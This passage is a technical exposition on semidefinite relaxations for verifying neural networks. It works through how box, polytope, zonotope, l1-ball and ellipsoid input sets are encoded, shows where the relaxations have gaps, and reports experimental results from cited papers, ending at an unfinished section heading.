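The encoding is also exact for a sum of quadratic functions that each depend on one variable, because the S-lemma applies to each coordinate separately. Azuma and colleagues use a similar separation for networks with one hidden layer and a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron receives a different input. For such a network, determining whether the SDP is exact reduces to determining whether it is exact for single neurons.

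### The minimum of x₁x₂

A gap can appear once the target contains a product of two different inputs. On the square [0, 1]², the minimum of x₁x₂ is 0. To prove x₁x₂ ≥ −d from the two box constraints, the solver needs multipliers such that

x₁x₂ + d − γ₁x₁(1 − x₁) − γ₂x₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 for all x₁ and x₂.

Swapping γ₁ and γ₂ gives another valid pair, and so does averaging the two pairs, so we can assume γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. The second-degree part, γ(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁x₂, must be nonnegative everywhere. At (1, −1) it equals 2γ − 1, so γ ≥ ½. On the line x₁ = x₂ = t, the whole expression is

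(2γ + 1)t² − 2γt + d,

and its minimum is d − γ²/(2γ + 1). Therefore d ≥ γ²/(2γ + 1). The right-hand side increases with γ, so the best choice is γ = ½, which gives d ≥ 1/8. The identity

x₁x₂ + 1/8 = ½x₁(1 − x₁) + ½x₂(1 − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂ − ½)²

shows that d = 1/8 works. The encoding proves −1/8, although the truth is 0.

In the moment form of the relaxation, the bound of −1/8 comes from averaging over two points, approximately (0.683, −0.183) and (−0.183, 0.683), at which x₁x₂ = −1/8. Both points lie outside the square, but x₁(1 − x₁) is positive at one and equally negative at the other, so its average is 0 and the pair satisfies the relaxation. Adding the constraint x₁x₂ ≥ 0, obtained by multiplying the lower limits x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, raises the bound to 0.

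### What the other products add

The 2n linear inequalities of a box form 2n² − n pairs. The box matrix uses the n pairs that belong to a single coordinate. The others combine two coordinates, with four products for each pair i ≠ j:

- (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xⱼ − lⱼ) ≥ 0
- (uᵢ − xᵢ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0
- (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0
- (uᵢ − xᵢ)(xⱼ − lⱼ) ≥ 0

The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT) multiplies linear constraints together and treats each product of variables as a new unknown. For a 784-pixel image, using every product of constraints requires 1,228,528 multipliers instead of 784.

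On [−1, 1]², the four extra products amount to two conditions on the moment matrix:

|⟨x₁⟩ + ⟨x₂⟩| ≤ 1 + ⟨x₁x₂⟩ and |⟨x₁⟩ − ⟨x₂⟩| ≤ 1 − ⟨x₁x₂⟩.

If both averages are 0, the conditions only require ⟨x₁x₂⟩ to lie between −1 and 1, which the box constraints and Z ⪰ 0 already ensure. The extra products can therefore tighten a bound only if the relaxation's optimal solutions lie away from the center of the box. In the example on [0, 1]², the average was (¼, ¼), away from the center (½, ½).

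With two inputs, the full set of products is enough for every quadratic target. *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Anstreicher, 2007) cites a theorem that the moment matrices satisfying all of these products are exactly the averages of ξξᵀ over points of the square. A verifier can therefore prove as much with six multipliers as it could by searching over every valid P.

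Three inputs are already too many. Take a linear network with outputs x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ on the box [−1, 1]³, and ask how far the output can be from the origin. The squared distance is convex, so its maximum is at a corner. At least two coordinates agree at any corner, which makes the maximum 8. The box constraints prove only 9:

9 − (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₂ − x₃)² − (x₃ − x₁)² = 3Σ(1 − xᵢ²) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

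The extra products do not improve this, because the moment matrix with ⟨xᵢ⟩ = 0, ⟨xᵢ²⟩ = 1 and ⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩ = −½ satisfies all of them and gives 9. The example also shows that the verification target can be quadratic even when the network is linear, because a ball-shaped safe set makes the safety condition quadratic in the inputs.

Optimizing a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any relaxation solvable in polynomial time has a gap for some quadratic functions. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (Qiu and Yıldırım, 2023) gives a complete algebraic description of the targets for which the SDP with all products is exact.

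Anstreicher measured the typical benefit on 15 nonconvex quadratic problems over the box [0, 1]³⁰ with known optimal values:

| Constraints | Average gap | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| All products, without Z ⪰ 0 | 76.94% | about 1 second |
| Z ⪰ 0 with the n box constraints | 5.58% | about 1 second |
| Z ⪰ 0 with all products | 0.41% | over 200 seconds |

With everything included, the gap was zero to two decimal places on eight of the 15 problems. In a second experiment, which placed up to 50 points in a unit square as far apart as possible, the extra products did not change the SDP bound. Reflecting the square does not change that problem, so the relaxation has an optimal solution with every average at the center, where the extra products exclude nothing.

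### Why a network bound may not need them

Fazlyab and colleagues, who found no benefit from the extra products, give no figures for that test, but the structure of the SDP makes the result plausible. When the target is x₁x₂, the entry ⟨x₁x₂⟩ is the quantity being minimized. In a network with one hidden layer, the basic ReLU constraints contain squares of neuron outputs and products of neurons with inputs, but no products of two inputs. A linear safety condition contains none either. The entries ⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩ then matter only through Z ⪰ 0, and there may be enough freedom to make them satisfy the extra products without changing the bound. (Limits on the pre-activations do bring in products of inputs when the verifier uses them as quadratic constraints.)

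For a single neuron y = ReLU(s) with s = wᵀx + b on [−1, 1]ⁿ, we can prove that the extra products never help. The equation y² = sy gives ⟨(y − s/2)²⟩ = ⟨s²⟩/4, and therefore

⟨y⟩ ≤ ½(⟨s⟩ + √⟨s²⟩).

For a given ⟨s⟩, this limit is highest when ⟨s²⟩ is largest, which happens when each xᵢ is the sign of wᵢ times one shared variable t with ⟨t²⟩ = 1. The resulting moment matrix satisfies every product constraint of the box, so adding those constraints does not change the maximum. The minimum of y is exact without them, because y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s are linear constraints and the box encoding is exact for s.

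The result changes if the safety condition also involves the inputs, as it does when a verifier bounds the next state of a controlled system. Let y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]². The condition y ≤ x₁ always holds, since x₁ − y is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. With the two box constraints, the SDP proves only y ≤ x₁ + (√2 − 1)/2, an excess of about 0.207. Adding x₁x₂ ≥ 0 reduces the excess to 1/8:

x₁ + 1/8 − y = ½x₁(1 − x₁) + ½x₂(1 − x₂) + x₁x₂ + 2y(x₁ − x₂ − y) + 2(y − ½(x₁ − x₂) − ¼)².

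Products of inputs can therefore tighten a network bound, so the finding of Fazlyab and colleagues is not a general rule. The other three products don't reduce the excess further. With only two inputs, the products together are equivalent to allowing every valid P, so no better description of the square could remove the remaining 1/8. The missing constraints pair an input with the neuron. Two of them are x₂y ≥ 0 and x₁(y − x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0, and every moment matrix that attains the excess of 1/8 violates at least one of them.

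### Gains from constraints on hidden neurons

The clearest published gains on trained networks come from products that involve hidden neurons. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio started from an SDP with a smaller moment matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, then multiplied the limits on variables in one layer by the limits on variables in the next. In the first pair, this multiplies inputs by neurons.

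They also derived products within a single layer, including products of two inputs, but left them out of the experiments because adding every product takes a lot of computation and there is no guide to which of these to add first. For variables in adjacent layers, the size of the weight connecting them suggests which products to add first. They added at most 20% of the adjacent-layer products, beginning with the largest weights.

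The tests used the first 100 images of a standard set of handwritten digits. One network had five hidden layers and the other had eight, with 100 neurons in each layer. The last column gives the percentage of images on which an attack algorithm failed to fool the network, which is an upper limit on the percentage any verifier could certify.

| Hidden layers | Method for local bounds | Certified without products | Certified with products | Upper limit |
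|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | interval arithmetic | 60% | 82% | 91% |
| 5 | symbolic propagation (tighter) | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| 8 | interval arithmetic | 22% | 56% | 86% |
| 8 | symbolic propagation (tighter) | 35% | 70% | 86% |

The products helped in all four cases, even with the tighter local bounds. Solver time per image rose from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds on the smaller network and from 7,119 to 10,800 on the larger one. In a separate test on random networks with two inputs and 15 neurons per layer, the first 20% of the products accounted for most of the improvement, and the improvement was larger for deeper networks.

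Batten and colleagues had earlier added a simpler constraint, which keeps a neuron's output y on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph. For a neuron whose pre-activation x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraint is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). This is a linear cut, an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation's solution set. It closes the gap that the SDP left in the first section for the neuron on [−4, 1], where a linear program was exact.

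The same weakness appears in whole networks. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the SDP without the cut certified fewer images than a linear program at three of the perturbation sizes tested. Adding the cut makes the SDP's bound provably at least as tight as the linear program's.

On a network that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, Batten and colleagues' method certified 91% of the images, compared with 82% for the original SDP. The time per image fell from 3,974 to 160 seconds, mainly because Batten and colleagues removed inactive neurons and split the moment matrix by layer. The cut's contribution to the higher percentage is less clear, because the same method certified only 80% when Lan and colleagues ran it with the looser interval-arithmetic bounds. Much of the gain may therefore come from better local bounds.

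In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio later added linear constraints built from eigenvectors. They combined the SDP with branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller cases and can provably reduce the gap to zero.

Other experiments include products of inputs but do not measure their effect separately. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested the doubly nonnegative SDP, whose nonnegativity constraints cover split inputs, slacks of the box and neurons. They used random networks with two inputs and varying width and depth, 100 of each size. This SDP was exact in all but two instances, while the bounds of the plain SDP became looser as the networks grew. Brown and colleagues found large errors without these constraints, but they dropped the constraints for inputs and neurons together,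 so their results do not separate the two effects either.

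## Polytopes and zonotopes as input sets

A box lets every input vary independently, but real inputs are often linked. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and give readings x₁ and x₂. Their average lies between −1 and 1, and they never differ by more than 0.2. The smallest box around these pairs is [−1.1, 1.1]², which includes (1.1, −1.1), where the readings differ by 2.2. A network that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never outputs more than 0.2 on possible readings, but it reaches 2.2 on the box. A verifier that receives the box therefore cannot prove an upper bound below 2.2, however tight its relaxation is.

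A polytope can exclude the impossible pairs. It is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities Hx ≤ h, one for each row Hᵢ of the matrix H. For the sensors, the inequalities are x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2, x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.2, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.

### One product for each pair of inequalities

At every point of the polytope, all the numbers Hᵢx − hᵢ are negative or zero, so the product of any two is nonnegative:

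(Hᵢx − hᵢ)(Hⱼx − hⱼ) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues give each product a multiplier Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add them up. The sum is (Hx − h)ᵀΓ(Hx − h), which equals [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] for

P = [HᵀΓH  −HᵀΓh; −hᵀΓH  hᵀΓh].

Here Γ is a symmetric matrix with nonnegative entries and zeros on its diagonal, so a polytope with m inequalities has m(m − 1)/2 multipliers.

For the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the three products are x₁x₂, x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂). With multipliers a, b and c in that order,

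P = [−2b  a−b−c  b; a−b−c  −2c  c; b  c  0].

For a box, this encoding contains every product of two limits, including the n that make up the box matrix.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which verifies control loops over several time steps, uses the same matrix but allows positive entries on the diagonal of Γ. These entries only add a positive semidefinite term to P, which never helps the verifier, so the two versions give the same bounds.

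### The mirror image

A constraint formed by multiplying two inequalities can also hold at points that violate both, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. For example, the quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 has only one pair of inequalities, and their product is x₁x₂ ≥ 0. Every point in the opposite quadrant, such as (1, 1), also satisfies this constraint. A verifier with this description could not prove any upper bound on x₁, although x₁ ≤ 0 is one of the inequalities that define the set.

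In general, a point that violates every inequality still satisfies every product constraint. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore state that the product constraints describe the set exactly if no point satisfies Hx > h in every row. Their proof takes a point outside the set, which violates some inequality but, by the condition, not all of them. They pair a violated inequality with a satisfied one and conclude that the product is negative. But if the satisfied inequality holds with equality, the product is zero and does not exclude the point.

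The half-line x₁ = 0, x₂ ≤ 0 shows that this can happen. Written as inequalities, it is x₁ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0. No point has both x₁ > 0 and −x₁ > 0, so the condition holds. The products are

−x₁² ≥ 0,  x₁x₂ ≥ 0,  −x₁x₂ ≥ 0.

They force x₁ = 0 but leave x₂ free, so (0, 1) satisfies all three.

The correct condition is that no point outside the set satisfies Hx ≥ h. Suppose y satisfies every product constraint but violates inequality r, so Hᵣy − hᵣ > 0. Then every other Hⱼy − hⱼ must be at least zero, because its product with Hᵣy − hᵣ is nonnegative, and so Hy ≥ h. Conversely, any y with Hy ≥ h satisfies every product constraint.

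Every nonempty bounded polytope X meets this condition. Suppose some y outside X had Hy ≥ h. Take any x in X and move from x directly away from y, to x + t(x − y) with t ≥ 0. Since Hx ≤ h ≤ Hy,

H(x + t(x − y)) = Hx + t(Hx − Hy) ≤ h.

The whole ray would lie in X, which is impossible if X is bounded. The argument holds even if the polytope has no interior. Both examples that failed are unbounded.

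For an unbounded set, adding the trivial inequality 0 ≤ 1 as an extra row of H and h ensures that the quadratic constraints exclude every point outside the set. Multiplying this row by each of the others gives hᵢ − Hᵢx ≥ 0, so the constraints include the original linear inequalities.

### The linear inequalities follow from the products

Brown and colleagues list the linear input constraints among those that this encoding leaves out. Leaving them out does not weaken the encoding if the polytope is bounded and has an interior.

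Let sᵢ = hᵢ − Hᵢx be the slack of inequality i. Because the polytope is bounded, there are positive weights αᵢ for which the weighted sum of the rows Hᵢ is zero (a standard result known as Stiemke's lemma). In the weighted sum of the slacks, x then cancels, leaving a constant:

α₁s₁ + … + αₘsₘ = β.

All the slacks are positive at an interior point, so β > 0. Multiplying the equation by one slack sₖ gives

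βsₖ = Σ αᵢsᵢsₖ + αₖsₖ²,

where the sum runs over all i ≠ k. The right-hand side contains only products from the list and a square, so the SDP can derive sₖ ≥ 0 without a separate multiplier. For the triangle, the identity for the first side is

x₁ = x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) + x₁².

It follows that the encoding gives the exact maximum of any linear function over the polytope, as a linear program would.

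Squaring the equation for β instead shows that the products also limit the squares of the inputs:

Σ αᵢαⱼsᵢsⱼ = β² − Σ αᵢ²sᵢ²,

with the sum on the left over all i ≠ j. The left side is nonnegative on the list of products, so Σ αᵢ²sᵢ² ≤ β². This is an ellipsoid around the polytope. For the triangle it is x₁² + x₂² + (1 − x₁ − x₂)² ≤ 1, an ellipse through the three corners. Without some such limit, the SDP could not bound even a single ReLU.

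As with boxes, P cannot supply products of an input slack and a neuron.

### Dropping inequalities and dropping pairs

The number of products grows with the square of the number of inequalities, so it helps to remove redundant inequalities. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), a verification algorithm for robotic systems, tests each inequality with a linear program that maximizes Hᵢx subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most hᵢ, inequality i is redundant. Before solving these linear programs, RPM uses a faster bounding-box test that finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities.

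Redundant quadratic constraints can tighten an SDP, so deleting a redundant inequality might seem risky. Here it is safe. If inequality k follows from the others, then its slack is a nonnegative combination of theirs plus a constant, sₖ = μ₀ + Σ μᵢsᵢ, where all the μ's are nonnegative. Multiplying by another slack sⱼ gives

sₖsⱼ = μ₀sⱼ + μⱼsⱼ² + Σ μᵢsᵢsⱼ,

with the sum over i ≠ j. The remaining products and squares already imply that every term on the right is nonnegative, so the deleted products would have added nothing.

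Dropping pairs while keeping the inequalities is riskier. One simple rule keeps a pair only if its two hyperplanes, Hᵢx = hᵢ and Hⱼx = hⱼ, meet in the polytope. In two dimensions, this keeps the products of neighboring sides. On a box, it discards exactly the n products in the box matrix, because opposite faces are parallel.

On the square [−1, 1]² it leaves four products:

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), (1 − x₁)(1 + x₂), (1 + x₁)(1 − x₂), (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂).

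These constraints describe the square exactly, and they imply the linear inequalities. For example, the first two add up to 2(1 − x₁). But none of them contains x₁² or x₂², so the SDP doesn't bound these terms from above. It therefore gives no finite upper bound on ReLU(x₁) unless local bounds supply one, as with the interval described by linear inequalities alone.

The problem can also arise without parallel sides. For a regular pentagon with the average input at its center and uncorrelated input coordinates, each with variance t, the average of sᵢsⱼ is its value at the center plus t times the dot product of Hᵢ and Hⱼ. Neighboring sides have outward normals 72° apart, so this dot product is positive and their products allow t to grow without limit. Non-neighboring sides have normals 144° apart, so the dot product is negative and their products limit t.

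A user who wants to drop pairs can check whether some allowed Γ still makes HᵀΓH negative definite. This check is a small LMI, and if it is feasible, the squares stay bounded. For a box, keeping the products of opposite faces is enough.

### Zonotopes

The sensor set has a shorter description. Let λ₁ and λ₂ range over [0, 1] independently, and set

x₁ = −1.1 + 2λ₁ + 0.2λ₂,  x₂ = −0.9 + 2λ₁ − 0.2λ₂.

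A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map. It is the set of points c + Aλ with every λᵢ in [0, 1], and the columns of A are its generators. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional cube.

Fazlyab and colleagues encode it with an auxiliary LMI. They look for a matrix P and a diagonal matrix Γ of nonnegative multipliers, one per generator, such that

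[A c; 0 1]ᵀ P [A c; 0 1] + [2Γ  −Γ1; −1ᵀΓ  0] ⪰ 0,

where the bold role of the vector of ones falls to **1**, so that Γ**1** lists the multipliers in a column. Multiplying by [λ;1] on both sides gives

[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 2Σ γᵢλᵢ(1 − λᵢ).

The right-hand side is nonnegative when every λᵢ lies in [0, 1], so P is valid on the zonotope. However, some valid matrices fail the test. For example, x₁x₂ ≥ 0 holds when the zonotope is the unit square, but no Γ satisfies the test because the best lower bound obtainable from the box constraints is x₁x₂ ≥ −1/8.

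There is a simpler way, which does not need P at all. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, point out that the first layer of the network can absorb the affine map. They treat zonotopes centered at the origin, but a shift only changes the biases:

W₀x + b₀ = (W₀A)λ + (W₀c + b₀).

The variables λ now replace x, and their input set is a box, which needs one multiplier per generator. If the safety condition also contains x, as it does for a controlled system, we substitute c + Aλ there too. In the sensor example, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.4λ₂ − 0.2, which ranges over [−0.2, 0.2]. The SDP then proves the exact bound of 0.2.

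Any property that can be proved with the auxiliary LMI can also be proved by substitution, using the same Γ. The converse holds if the generators span the input space. Given Γ from the substituted problem, let p(x) be the largest value of 2Σ γᵢλᵢ(1 − λᵢ) over all real λ with c + Aλ = x. This maximum is a quadratic function of x, and its matrix satisfies both the auxiliary LMI and the main LMI. The choice between the encodings then depends only on size. Substitution gives the main LMI one row per generator instead of one row per input, while the auxiliary LMI leaves the main one at its original size.

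Substitution has two practical advantages. First, interval arithmetic can compute local bounds directly from the box in λ, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab note that bounding neurons over a general polytope requires linear programs. They use branch and bound, and add that general polytopes are also difficult to split into smaller pieces. Second, the SDP has fewer input variables when there are fewer generators than inputs. If the only perturbation of a 784-pixel image is a uniform change in brightness, one generator describes it, and the SDP has one input variable instead of 784.

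### Facets and generators

A zonotope is also a polytope, so the pairwise products would work for it too. But a few generators can produce many facets (flat sides), and each facet needs an inequality. A zonotope with g generators in general position in n dimensions has 2·C(g, n − 1) facets, where C(g, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 generators. Ten generators in three dimensions give 90 facets and therefore 4,005 products, each with its own multiplier, while the box in λ needs 10 multipliers.

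The 10 multipliers can prove less than the 4,005 products, for the same reason that the box matrix can prove less than all the products of a box. We can close that gap by using every product of the limits on λ, and there are only 190 of those. They imply all 4,005 facet products. To see why, take a facet with outward normal Hₖ and write aᵢ for the i-th generator. The slack of the facet is

hₖ − Hₖx = Σ₊ Hₖaᵢ(1 − λᵢ) + Σ₋ |Hₖaᵢ|λᵢ,

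where Σ₊ runs over the generators with Hₖaᵢ > 0 and Σ₋ over those with Hₖaᵢ < 0. Each facet slack is thus a nonnegative combination of the slacks λᵢ and 1 − λᵢ. When we multiply two such combinations, every term is a product from the list of 190 or a square.

Most polytopes are not zonotopes. A zonotope and each of its faces must be symmetric about their centers, so a triangle is not a zonotope. *Constrained* zonotopes need not be symmetric. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) defines one as the set of points c + Gξ where every ξᵢ lies in [−1, 1] and ξ satisfies some linear equations. Every bounded polytope can be described this way. If a user intersects a zonotope with a half-space, for example to exclude physically impossible readings, the result is a constrained zonotope. *Out of the Shadows* constrains ξ with linear inequalities instead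 of equations.

Both versions are lifted descriptions, which add variables to simplify the inequalities. For the SDP, we should include each equation on ξ together with its squared version, or use the equations to eliminate some variables. An inequality on the box variables gives new products with each box limit.

### The ℓ₁ ball

Suppose an adversary can change the inputs by at most ε in total, either by changing one input by ε or by spreading smaller changes over many. The set of allowed changes x is the ℓ₁ ball, |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ ε. Simpler shapes fit this set badly. In ten dimensions, the largest value of x₁ + … + x₁₀ is ε over the set itself, about 3.16ε over the smallest Euclidean ball containing it, and 10ε over the smallest box containing it.

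The ℓ₁ ball has one facet for every choice of signs σᵢ = ±1, with the inequality σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ ≤ ε. That makes 1,024 facets in ten dimensions. From three dimensions on, its facets are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, so it is not a zonotope. But a lift with n extra variables tᵢ works:

tᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0,  tᵢ + xᵢ ≥ 0,  ε − Σ tᵢ ≥ 0.

Each tᵢ is an upper limit on |xᵢ|, and the limits must fit within the budget. There are 2n + 1 inequalities. Every facet slack is again a sum of the lifted slacks,

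ε − Σ σᵢxᵢ = (ε − Σ tᵢ) + Σ (tᵢ − σᵢxᵢ),

so the products of the lifted inequalities imply all the products of facets.

We can also avoid the extra variables, at some cost in tightness. On the ℓ₁ ball |xᵢ| ≤ ε, so γᵢxᵢ² + gᵢxᵢ is at most (εγᵢ + |gᵢ|)|xᵢ| for any γᵢ ≥ 0 and any gᵢ. If δ is at least εγᵢ + |gᵢ| for every i, adding these up gives the valid inequality

δε − Σ (γᵢxᵢ² + gᵢxᵢ) ≥ 0.

The solver chooses γ, g and δ, a total of 2n + 1 unknowns. Setting γ = 0 recovers every facet inequality, so the description is exact and gives exact bounds on linear functions. The γ terms keep the squares bounded.

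The compact encoding lacks any product of two different inputs. For example, let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The true maximum of y is 1, and the facet product (1 − x₁ − x₂)(1 + x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0 suffices to prove it. The compact encoding proves only y ≤ (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21. The moment matrix that attains this value has ⟨x₁⟩ = ⟨x₂⟩ = ½ and ⟨x₁²⟩ = ⟨x₂²⟩ = ⟨x₁x₂⟩ = ½, so the average of (x₁ + x₂)² is 2, twice what the facet product allows.

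| Input set | Encoding | Multipliers or unknowns | Extra input variables | Always as tight as facet products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, 10 generators in 3 dimensions | Facet products | 4,005 | 0 | yes |
| | Box in λ, one product per generator | 10 | 7 | no |
| | Box in λ, all products | 190 | 7 | yes |
| ℓ₁ ball in 10 dimensions | Facet products | 523,776 | 0 | yes |
| | Lift, all products | 210 | 10 | yes |
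| | Compact encoding | 21 | 0 | no |

For a 784-pixel image, the ℓ₁ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴ facets, which is too many to list. The lift has only 1,569 inequalities, but their 1,230,096 pairwise products are still too many for most solvers, so a user would have to select some of them. The user could start with the compact encoding's 1,569 unknowns, then add products of inputs that feed strongly into the same neuron.

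## Ellipsoids and confidence regions as input sets

A single quadratic inequality describes an ellipsoid exactly, whereas a polytope requires a product for each pair of sides. Ellipsoids are the natural input sets when the sum of an adversary's squared changes is limited. They also suit random inputs for which the user knows only the mean and the covariance.

### Two forms of the same matrix

Fazlyab and colleagues write an ellipsoid as the set of x with ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Squaring both sides gives 1 − (Ax + b)ᵀ(Ax + b) ≥ 0. With a multiplier τ ≥ 0, the matrix of this inequality is

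P = τ[−AᵀA  −Aᵀb; −bᵀA  1 − bᵀb].

The other common form uses the center x̄ and a positive definite shape matrix V. The ellipsoid is the set of x with (x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ 1, and

P = τ[−V⁻¹  V⁻¹x̄; x̄ᵀV⁻¹  1 − x̄ᵀV⁻¹x̄].

The eigenvectors of V point along the axes of the ellipsoid, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the half-lengths of those axes.

The first form converts to the second with V = (AᵀA)⁻¹ and x̄ = −A⁻¹b. The second converts back with A = V^(−1/2) and b = −V^(−1/2)x̄. Other choices of A and b describe the same ellipsoid and give the same matrix P, because rotating the vector Ax + b does not change its length.

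For example, the ellipse (x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)² ≤ 1 has center (1, 1) and V = [1 0; 0 2]. Both forms give

P = τ[−1 0 1; 0 −½ ½; 1 ½ −½].

### What one multiplier can prove

By the S-lemma, no other valid matrix lets the verifier prove more about an ellipsoid with an interior, so τ is the only unknown that P needs in any dimension. Bounds on linear functions are exact. On the unit ball, the maximum of cᵀx is ‖c‖, and the proof is

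2(‖c‖ − cᵀx) = ‖c‖(1 − ‖x‖²) + ‖c‖ · ‖x − c/‖c‖‖².

For a general ellipsoid, the maximum is cᵀx̄ + √(cᵀVc).

The SDP bound on a neuron's output can still be loose when the input set is an ellipsoid. As x ranges over the ellipsoid, the neuron's pre-activation wᵀx + b ranges over an interval, and the SDP gives the same bound as if that interval were the input set. If the interval is [−4, 1], the bound is again 25/24, while the true maximum is 1.

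For an interval, the missing constraint was the product of the bound 1 − x ≥ 0 and the neuron's output y. An ellipsoid has infinitely many linear bounds, one from the tangent plane at each boundary point, and each can be multiplied by y. For the unit ball, the products are (1 − aᵀx)y ≥ 0 for every unit vector a. In the moment matrix, these are equivalent to the single convex constraint ‖⟨yx⟩‖ ≤ ⟨y⟩, and adding it closes this gap.

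### Singular matrices and flat ellipsoids

If A is singular, the inequality ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1 does not limit x in some directions. With A = [1 0; 0 0] and b = 0, it describes the strip |x₁| ≤ 1, where x₂ can be any number, so the SDP correctly gives no finite upper bound on ReLU(x₂). With the same A and b = (0, 1), the inequality becomes x₁² + 1 ≤ 1, or −x₁² ≥ 0. This constraint, which holds only on the line x₁ = 0, is Hall's counterexample to the S-lemma for sets without an interior.

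If V is singular, the ellipsoid is flat and V⁻¹ does not exist. This happens easily when V comes from data. A pixel that is black in every image has zero variance, and two sensors that always give the same reading have a singular covariance matrix.

One might describe the agreement of two sensors by −(x₁ − x₂)² ≥ 0. This constraint forces ⟨(x₁ − x₂)²⟩ to be zero in the moment matrix, so every feasible matrix has a zero eigenvalue. No positive definite matrix then satisfies the SDP's constraints, so the SDP is no longer strictly feasible, a condition that interior-point solvers depend on.

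Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, studied the same condition in deep networks, where depth, rather than a flat input set, causes it. They computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the average fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, their solver finished on only 18% of the problems with ten layers and on none with 16.

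Adding a small multiple δI to V makes it invertible, and the larger ellipsoid still contains the original. But V⁻¹ then has entries of order 1/δ, which causes numerical trouble of its own. A change of variables avoids both problems. Factor V as LLᵀ, where L has as many columns as the rank of V, and write

x = x̄ + Lu, with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

As with zonotopes, the network's first layer absorbs the map. The input set is now the unit ball in u, with P = τ[−I 0; 0 1], and has no flat directions. For two sensors with V = [1 1; 1 1], L is the column (1, 1), so u is a single number between −1 and 1. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ becomes 0, and the SDP bounds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) exactly.

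The substitution also helps with ellipsoids that are merely thin, because it keeps the very large entries of V⁻¹ out of the SDP. It does not change the bound in exact arithmetic.

### Putting a ball around a box

Suppose the true input set is the box [−1, 1]ⁿ and we replace it with an ellipsoid to save multipliers. The ellipsoid of least volume that contains the box is the ball of radius √n. To prove this, take any ellipsoid ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1 that contains the 2ⁿ corners. The average of ‖Ax + b‖² over the corners is tr(AᵀA) + ‖b‖². Each value averaged is at most 1, so tr(AᵀA) ≤ 1. The eigenvalues of AᵀA therefore average at most 1/n, and det(AᵀA) ≤ n⁻ⁿ by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The ellipsoid's volume is the unit ball's volume divided by |det A|, so it is at least n^(n/2) times the unit ball's volume. The ball of radius √n has exactly this volume.

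The exact maximum of cᵀx rises from |c₁| + … + |cₙ| on the box to √n‖c‖ on the ball. How much that costs depends on the direction:

| Direction of c | Growth of the bound | With 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, all \|cᵢ\| equal | none | 1 |
| Random, independent Gaussian entries, large n | √(π/2) | about 1.25 |
| Along one axis | √n | 28 |

A neuron that weights all pixels about equally loses little, whereas a neuron that looks at a few pixels loses a lot.

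The ball compares worse with the box when measured by volume. It has about 1.57 times the volume of the box for n = 2 and 249 times for n = 10. In high dimensions, each further input roughly doubles the ratio. Most of the extra volume lies beyond the faces of the box, where it does not affect a function that increases toward a corner.

The two-neuron example from the first section shows the effect on a network. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2, and the SDP with the box matrix gives an upper bound of 1 + √2, about 2.41. With the disc of radius √2, it gives 2√2, about 2.83. This bound is exact for the disc, since the input (√2, 0) attains it, but it is looser for the box because the disc includes points outside the box.

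The box matrix with equal multipliers describes this ball, so the box's n multipliers never give a worse result than the ball's single multiplier. Using the ball also doesn't make the main LMI smaller. Replacing a box input set with the ball therefore has little benefit in a semidefinite verifier.

### Putting a box around a ball

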